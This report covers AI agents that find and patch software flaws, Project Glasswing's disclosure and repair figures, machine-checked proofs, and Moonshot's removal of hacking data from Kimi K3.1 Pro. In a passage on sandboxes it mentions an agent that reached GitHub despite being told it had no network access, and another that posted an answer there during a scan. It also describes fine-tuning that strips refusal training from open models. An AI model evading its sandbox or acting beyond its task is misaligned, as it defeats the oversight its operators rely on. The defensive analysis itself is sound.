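Foreign applicants face further uncertainty in the other tiers. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, so a country's laws can count against an honest company. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI counts defence and police organisations among its Daybreak users. Neither lab has published how many applicants it turns down or where they are based,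 so outsiders cannot tell how often nationality decides who gets access.

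## Codex Security, Claude Security and CodeMender: agents that find and repair flaws

A lab's safeguards apply only to its own models, so an attacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open model instead. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can use it, whichever model they have. This is the main reason the labs also build defensive agents, which look for flaws in software, confirm them and help to fix them.

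The labs have a commercial reason too. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a "land grab" in the application security market, where OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products.

According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders start with two advantages: they can give agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers get open models of similar ability. Access to the code is not an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read it too. The lead in models is temporary, so defenders have to repair what they find before open models catch up.

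### From threat model to patch

Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes how security teams do this work with Claude. They start with a threat model, a document that lists who might attack the software, which parts they can reach and which inputs the software can trust. For example, if a program crashes when its settings file contains a very long line, but only the administrator can change that file, the crash is a bug that an attacker can't exploit. One team reproduced its findings on a large project but still had a false-positive rate of 40%, because the developers considered some of them outside the project's threat model. Another team found that 90% of Claude's findings were exploitable when the threat model was well defined.

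The team then builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where agents can safely run attacks. Instructions alone do not isolate an agent. One team told the model that it had no network access when it did, and the model found it could download files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Another team's agent answered a question on GitHub during a scan. The copy must also match the software the company runs. One scan reported a flaw that existed only because the agent had downloaded an old version of a library.

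Short prompts work better than long checklists when searching for flaws, because checklists tend to narrow what the model tries. Teams divide the code among several agents, since agents without separate assignments mostly find the same shallow bugs. Past flaws are a good place to start. One team had the model check whether old repairs were complete and whether developers had applied them everywhere, and found three exploitable flaws in an hour.

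The searching agent should report even unlikely candidates, because agents that Anthropic also asked to judge their own findings discarded real flaws. A separate agent judges the findings instead. It sees the finding and the code but not the first agent's reasoning, and it tries to prove the finding wrong. Across the teams Anthropic worked with, this step roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring the second agent to build a working demonstration of the flaw cut false positives almost to zero.

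Suppose a search produces 100 candidate flaws, of which 60 are exploitable. To halve the share of bad findings from 40% to 20%, the team has to discard 25 of the 40 bad ones, which leaves 75 reports to read. Keeping only findings with a working demonstration would remove almost all of the 40. But if the agent can build a demonstration for only 50 of the 60 real flaws, the team also loses the other ten. Anthropic therefore suggests keeping unproven findings and marking them as such.

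The team then triages the reports, merging duplicates with the same underlying cause and ranking the rest by how easily an attacker could use them. As a starting point, Anthropic rates a flaw critical or high if anyone can exploit it remotely without logging in or meeting any other condition. One or two conditions make it medium, and three or more make it low.

Before repairing a flaw, the agent writes a test that fails on the existing code. It then makes the smallest change that removes the cause, and the patch goes through four checks:

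- The patched program has to build and pass the new test.
- The original exploit has to stop working, which catches patches that do nothing.
- The existing tests still have to pass, which catches patches that break something else.
- A new agent attacks the patched code, which can reveal that the repair was incomplete.

The third check depends on the quality of the project's tests, and one team's most common problem was patches so restrictive that they cut off other services the software needed. A developer therefore still has to approve the patch. Developers also know about planned changes and local requirements that the agent may lack information about.

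### A PHP flaw, from discovery to release

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described the repair of critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs a large share of websites. Calif, a security company taking part in OpenAI's initiative of the same name to repair open-source software, found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, another security company, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one.

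PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release. Wiz, Cloudflare and other partners helped with research and prepared protections, so that some defences were ready before the flaws became public. The effort took about two months. Much of that time probably went into coordination, because a PHP patch is of little use until many website operators install it.

Two companies independently found the same flaw at around the same time, which is good evidence that it was real but also suggests that an attacker could have found it. Keeping a flaw secret for two months is riskier when many people have agents that can search the same code.

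### How the labs' agents compare

OpenAI's agent began in 2025 as Aardvark. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented it as a GPT-5-powered security researcher that attached a proposed patch to each finding for a person to review. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026 and offered it to paying ChatGPT customers. The agent drafts a threat model that the customer can edit, tests suspected flaws in a sandbox where possible and proposes fixes.

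OpenAI reported that Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in 30 days of beta testing and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. OpenAI also said the false-positive rate fell by more than half during the beta, but did not give the rate itself in the announcement. A drop from 60% to 29% would fit that description, as would a drop from 6% to 2.9%, but the first would leave customers with far more false alarms to review.

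VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software that decades of expert review had missed, and that Anthropic launched Claude Code Security 15 days later, in February 2026. By May, Anthropic was offering its enterprise customers a tool called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

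Google divides the work between two agents. Big Sleep, which SC Media dates to 2024, looks for flaws. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes patches and tests them. It can also rewrite code that nobody has attacked yet. In one case, it added checks to an image library so that a class of memory errors would stop the program instead of giving an attacker control. Such rewrites can protect against flaws nobody has found, but they change more code, so developers have more to review.

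| | Codex Security | Claude Security | Big Sleep | CodeMender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Customers' code; open-source projects | Enterprise customers' own code | Widely used software, much of it open source | Open-source projects |
| Task | Find, confirm and propose fixes | Find and propose fixes | Find and reproduce | Write and test patches |
| Human role | Developers review and apply fixes | Developers review and apply fixes | An expert checks reports before Google sends them | Researchers review patches before submitting them |
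| A published result | Over 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed (June 2026) | Over 2,100 flaws patched in three weeks (May 2026) | 20 flaws reported in open-source software (August 2025) | 72 fixes contributed in six months (October 2025) |

These results can't be used to rank the agents, because a finding in a customer's private code may be trivial, while a patch to an open-source library may protect millions of people. Google's figures are also more than a year old, and models have become much better at this work since then.

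### What counts as a fix?

In April 2026, OpenAI said that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. "Contributed" could mean that the agent found the flaw, confirmed someone else's report or wrote the patch. The figure also doesn't distinguish flaws that developers would soon have found without the agent from flaws they had overlooked for years.

According to the March results, Codex Security had flagged 11,353 serious problems in a single month, so 3,000 fixes would be about a quarter of those. The share fixed was probably lower by April, because the agent kept finding more problems.

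OpenAI says that by June, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. Reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. The reviewers' figure is better evidence because a person looked at each case. The system may only check whether a later scan still reports the finding, in which case it would also count flaws that the later scan missed and flaws in code that developers deleted for other reasons.

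If a scanner detects a given flaw in 80% of scans, the next scan will miss about 200 of every 1,000 unrepaired flaws, and those flaws will look fixed. The number of patches that developers accepted and that stopped the original exploit would be a more informative figure.

Outsiders can check some of this for Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits, a security company, lists issues found in projects such as the AI software vLLM and the network tool Scapy, and gives a severity and a proposed code change for each. Because the projects are open source, anyone can look up whether the maintainers accepted the change.

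### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic reported that in the first month of Project Glasswing, partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't see most of the partners' work, because companies often patch their own products without announcing each flaw.

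Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them critical or high. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as critical or high. Anthropic assumed that the same proportion of all 6,202 would be confirmed as critical or high, and so estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 such flaws. That estimate would be too high if reviewers had started with the most convincing candidates.

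Far fewer repairs followed. The May figures below come from a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from Anthropic's update. The November figures come from *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), which compares Anthropic's figures with its critics'.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
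| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, maintainers sometimes patched without a public notice, and the volunteers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to those 1,596 early reports. Anthropic follows the industry convention of waiting 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and by November that period had ended for all of them. Even if all 629 patches had been for these reports, 967 (61%) would still have had no recorded patch. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates or problems that maintainers decided not to fix.

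VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws fixed and 15 new fixes since September. VulnCheck took these numbers from a status field in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The 629 figure comes from Anthropic's dashboard, which counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard showed 421 such flaws in September, so it added 208 in the two months in which the ledger added 15. The dashboard is the better guide to repairs, but the gap suggests that Anthropic does not keep its ledger up to date.

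VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding service. His service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and developers have fixed 80% of them, which he credits to thorough checks before each report. The number of reports per project does not seem to explain the difference from Anthropic's fix rate, since he sent eight on average and Anthropic sent about seven and a half. But his projects may have had more responsive maintainers, and 15 projects is a small sample.

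### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings reviewed by November were valid. An early batch of five Mythos findings in curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products, was much less impressive. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rated as low severity.

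A later batch did little better. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. Curl decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet decided on nine. It therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 decided cases. Cornelißen notes that the count comes from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg, which Cornelißen could not view.

The two rates measure different things. Anthropic counts duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix as valid, so a valid finding can be a real, reproducible bug without being a vulnerability under the project's own threat model. The same problem gave one of Anthropic's teams its 40% false-positive rate. Experts had also searched curl's code for years, so it may have had few serious flaws left to find. The 94.2% rate fairly measures how often the model describes a real bug, but it greatly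 overstates how often a maintainer will have something urgent to repair.

Severity ratings have the same weakness. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. When an agent rates nearly everything as urgent, its ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

Schneier also objected to the secrecy. Responding to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would have helped attackers. Outsiders have since been able to check parts of the record against the ledger, and much of the later criticism depends on it.

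### The patching bottleneck

Between early September and 2 November, Anthropic added about 215 findings a day, while maintainers patched about four a day. More searching does little to close a gap like this, because someone has to confirm each finding, write a patch that breaks nothing else and publish a new version.

In many open-source projects, the person who must fix a flaw is a volunteer. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a sole maintainer who received seven such flaws and fixed them one at a time would need 14 weeks, slightly more than the 90 days before Anthropic may publish the details. Maintainers also receive reports from many other people who use agents, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

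Anthropic's own reviewers were a bottleneck as well. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October they had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service sends reports immediately, without human review, to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Faster warnings may be worth the extra work for those projects, but their maintainers now have to do the checking that Anthropic's paid reviewers did before.

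Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers effort, but attackers can read about these flaws before a patch exists.

Paying engineers to write patches addresses the shortage more directly. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a project by Red Hat, the IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software. Its 400 repairs are substantial compared with the 629 patches that followed Anthropic's reports. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers handle bug reports, and OpenAI gives maintainers free access to Codex Security.

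### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

An attacker can skip most of the work that slows defenders down. If an agent produces 100 candidate flaws, the attacker needs only one that works. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) describes someone who published exploits for at least 15 products in June without warning the makers and claimed to have found the flaws with models such as GPT-5.5 Codex. Some were minor, but attackers soon exploited at least two of the published flaws.

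Repairing most flaws may not be enough. Suppose an attacker's agent finds ten flaws in the software that a company uses, and each has a 90% chance of having already been repaired, independently of the others. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If each had a 99% chance of having been repaired, that figure would be under 10%. The last few repairs therefore do much more to stop this attacker than the first ones. A company with several layers of defence is safer, because an attacker may need a working flaw in each layer.

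Patches can also help attackers. When maintainers repair an open-source program, the change is public, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues agents can turn such clues into working exploits. This weakens the traditional embargo, in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until a fix is ready.

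Suppose a company installs patches after 30 days, and an attacker used to need 20 days to work out an exploit from a patch, leaving the company exposed for ten days. If an agent builds the exploit in one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. To get back to ten days, the company would have to install patches within 11 days. Anthropic usually withholds the technical details for 45 days after a patch is available, but this provides little protection against an attacker who can read the patch itself.

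Some devices never receive the patch for a known flaw. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw, but each manufacturer has to include the new version in its own software, and each owner has to install the update. If the manufacturer of an old router has stopped issuing updates, the router keeps the flaw, and attackers can read about it in the public notice. The owner can only replace the router or restrict what can connect to it.

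VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. It treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number should also be low if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing how often attackers exploited these flaws and equally severe ones that other people found.

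Agents that find and repair flaws help defenders most when one organisation owns the code, writes the patch and installs it. Mozilla can send an updated browser to its users automatically, and a cloud company can patch its own servers the same day. Anthropic gives the same reason why Claude Security's customers made 2,100 repairs in three weeks, while open-source projects had made 97 by the same date. The benefit is much smaller for software that volunteers maintain and other companies build into devices, and when nobody updates the devices, better flaw-finding mostly helps attackers.

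In the long run, agents could find flaws before software is released, when fixing them takes little work and doesn't require users to install a patch. New software would then ship with fewer flaws. But old software will stay in use for years, and models that anyone can use can now find many of its flaws.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property. Within limits, it can establish that no flaws are left, which searching for them one at a time cannot do. It used to take experts years, which made it too expensive for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

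The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 inputs of just 16 bytes, and a computer testing a million a second would need around 10^25 years to try them all.

A proof can cover every input at once. The researchers turned each fuzz test into a precise statement that the program exits normally on any input of up to 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then had to prove it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person could read all of this,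 so a program called the Rocq Prover checks each step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

A statement about a program cannot be proved if a bug makes it false, so the work also exposed bugs. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. Attackers often use such errors to take control of a program.

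The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into the code, or about two per library. They don't cover functions that these tests never call. The proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or phones use, running in a simplified model of Linux. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a mistake by the compiler, which translates source code into instructions, cannot slip past them. But a new version of the library needs its own proof, and so does the same source code compiled for another processor, because the resulting program is different.

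A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Such mistakes are called logic bugs. For example, Codex Security found a way past two-factor authentication in Gogs, a program for hosting code. A login check that admits the wrong person may cause no memory error, so a proof that the code has no memory errors would not rule it out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of finding them with language models and found that the simplest methods worked best.

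Verification can also cover logic if someone first writes down exactly what the program should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, follows the published standard for its format. Most software has no such standard. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but their point is sound, because a login system can be proved to follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification doesn't require a password.

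### Agents against live attacks

The labs have published much less about agents that detect attacks as they happen. Anthropic used Claude to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign, and Hugging Face used an open model to reconstruct the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but both agents analysed records of what had already happened.

Anthropic's clearest example of prevention is a fraud case. An attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped the bank, a Glasswing partner, detect and stop the payment. The company does not say what the model detected, whether the bank's usual checks would also have stopped the transfer, or how many legitimate payments the model flagged by mistake. This one success is therefore weak evidence of how well such a system would work in daily use.

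In July 2025, Google said its threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database built into a huge number of apps. The signs were too vague to identify the flaw, but the agent Big Sleep found it, and the developers could repair it before the attackers used it.

*Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later, larger effort, an October 2026 programme that pairs Anthropic's models, engineers and threat research with the expertise of security companies. A controlled test of defensive agents would provide better evidence than more anecdotes. AISI's Zero Energy network would suit such a test, because nobody investigated its alarms when OpenAI's models broke in. Putting a defensive agent in charge of those alarms would show how often it stopped the intruder, how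 early, and how much legitimate activity it interrupted.

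## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing attack material from a model anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Anyone can now copy and run the model, so Moonshot cannot withdraw it. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because that model ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed material about hacking from the later stages of training, hoping to make the model worse at attacks.

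### Why the usual safeguards don't apply

Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own or rented computers. The prompts never reach the lab, so it can't screen them with classifiers or search them in an investigation, and it has no account to ban. Limiting access to verified users doesn't help either, because unverified users can get the same file. The lab could publish a classifier along with the weights, but users could leave it switched off.

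Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for a home computer. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Many users will therefore pay another company to host the model, and that company could screen their requests. But customers who get blocked can find a less careful host or rent machines and run the model themselves.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is included when someone downloads the model, but users can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold an ability without removing it, so a little more training can make the model use it again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the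 weights. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist such tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo the existing ones.

Attackers may not need to go to that trouble with Moonshot's models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

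If a lab filters attack material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes more effort than removing a refusal.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws with more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to two sources. The first was security-related content in the data for mid-training, a stage in which labs train the model on more high-quality and specialised text. The second was a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

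Moonshot AI removed attack material late in the model's development. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, and Moonshot does not appear to have repeated K3's initial training. The new model therefore probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company argued that open models help organisations check their own software, especially old systems that get little attention. Removing security data also makes the model less useful for this defensive work.

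A week earlier, China had proposed draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. If adopted, the rules might influence what a Chinese lab publishes, which matters because no one can restrict an open model after it is published.

### From 90.5% to 81%

Moonshot measured the effect of removing the attack material on its own exploit-development benchmark, comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. The benchmark uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing with the software's built-in protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says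 it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the filtered one gained 47.7, so removing the attack material reduced the improvement by only about a sixth. An attacker may be able to make up the difference with an extra try or two. If every task were equally hard and the three attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one on 54%. A fourth attempt would raise the filtered model's score to 89%, close to the unfiltered model's score after three.

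The test also seems to be small. The smallest number of tasks that could produce all four scores is 21, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If that is the true number, the filtered version failed four tasks and the unfiltered version failed two. If the removal had no effect and those six failures fell at random between the two versions, the filtered version would still have had at least four of them about a third of the time. So the comparison is too weak to establish that the removal had any effect, unless the test has many more tasks than 21.

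The true effect could also be larger than 9.5 points. When a model already solves nine tasks in ten, its score has little room to rise, so a harder test might separate the two versions more clearly. Moonshot's tasks look easier than the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 achieved full control on a third of Moonshot's tasks but, according to UK AISI and CAISI, on none of the 41 flaws.

Nobody outside Moonshot has checked the comparison, which would require the unfiltered version. Still, few developers publish results with and without a safeguard, and Moonshot did so even though the figures make its safeguard look weak.

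### AISI's test of the released model

Outsiders can test the filtered model, and AISI did so after the weights came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three simulated company networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the whole attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's newest models had broken into. There were too few successes to tell which model is better.

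Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had basic protections such as antivirus software but no active defenders, so the results may not apply to a well-guarded company.

Moonshot had said K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result roughly fits that claim, because Mythos 5 was four months old when K3.1 Pro launched. But most people could get only Fable 5, and its classifiers limited it to about the level of Opus 4.8. Many attackers could therefore do more with K3.1 Pro than with anything Anthropic would sell them.

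### Filtering out biology and medicine

Filtering has worked much better in research than it did for Moonshot. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and at AISI, wanted models that knew little about biological weapons. They compiled a list of related terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the initial training data. A gentler version sent flagged documents from a later stage of training to a small classifier, which kept many harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

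The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models scored low on questions related to biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the relevant text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a well-funded attacker could continue for much longer.

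*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a newer method that filters out individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of whole documents. A biology article with one paragraph on treating a disease can then stay in the training data without that paragraph. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. In one variant, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. In the other, the model still saw those tokens but was not trained to predict them.

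Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. The filtered model did little better than guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. It still learned to refuse medical questions, despite the worry that a model must understand a topic to recognise what it should decline.

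Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for a lab that trains large models. But K3.1 Pro is far outside the range Rathi and Radford tested, with more than 1,500 times as many parameters as their largest model.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether these results carry over even to other kinds of biological model. The study trains protein models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees, then measures how much compute it takes to restore the missing ability. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

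### Facts and skills

Medicine contains many facts that a model can't work out for itself. A model that has never read the correct dose of a drug can't derive it from general biology or run a clinical trial to find it. If the filter catches nearly every mention of the dose, the model won't know it.

Exploiting software depends much more on skills that ordinary programming also teaches. Knowing how a program stores data in memory helps a programmer both prevent memory errors and exploit them. Moonshot could not remove this understanding without making the model worse at coding, the ability it most wanted to advertise. An agent can also make up for missing knowledge by running the program, seeing where it crashes and adjusting its next attempt, which takes seconds and needs no laboratory.

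Long attacks also require persistence. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that K3 trails the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks. General training on long tasks improves those abilities, and K3.1 Pro received far more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of fields. This may be the main reason its score rose so much despite the removal of attack material.

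To hack a system, a model may need to know facts such as an obscure feature of a program or a technique that specialists have written up, but documents can supply these. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped against this, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. Security manuals and descriptions of past flaws are freely available, and free hacking tools contain much of the expertise in a form that an agent can run.

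The research on biology and medicine is therefore a poor guide to what filtering can do about hacking. Moonshot's result isn't a fair test of that research either, because the researchers trained their models on filtered data from the start, while Moonshot began with a trained model. A lab could settle the question by training two coding models from scratch, one without security material, and testing both with and without access to manuals. It could then measure how much retraining closes the gap. An attacker has little reason to retrain K3.1 Pro, since doing so would recover at most 9.5 points on Moonshot's test.

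### Are attackers moving to open models?

If open models are nearly as good at hacking as closed ones, blocking attackers on closed models may mostly send them to open ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on simulated networks, where attacks take longer. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In December, AISI found that the gap was broadly unchanged since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate from a combined index of hacking tests. The gap in general ability is smaller, averaging about four months on another index from the same publisher, the research group Epoch AI.

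So safeguards on closed models give defenders extra time. Fable 5 came out in June with classifiers restricting use of its hacking ability, and an open model of about the same underlying strength could be downloaded five months later. The NCSC expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed ones during 2027. AISI also found open models cheaper to run. A full-length run on one of its test networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can spend the savings on more attempts.

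The NCSC has seen attackers turn to open models, but also buy illegal access to commercial ones. The criminals in Anthropic's September report stole API keys to use Claude, and Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* lists a November report from Google about attackers with stolen credentials for language models. These thefts suggest that free models don't serve attackers as well, although a stolen account also saves them the cost of hardware.

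These reports probably understate the use of open models, because labs can only see misuse of their own services. Most of the evidence also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so it can't show whether that model changed attackers' habits. Investigators who seize an attacker's server can often see which model the agent was using. If they published those findings regularly, others could tell whether attackers were switching to open models.
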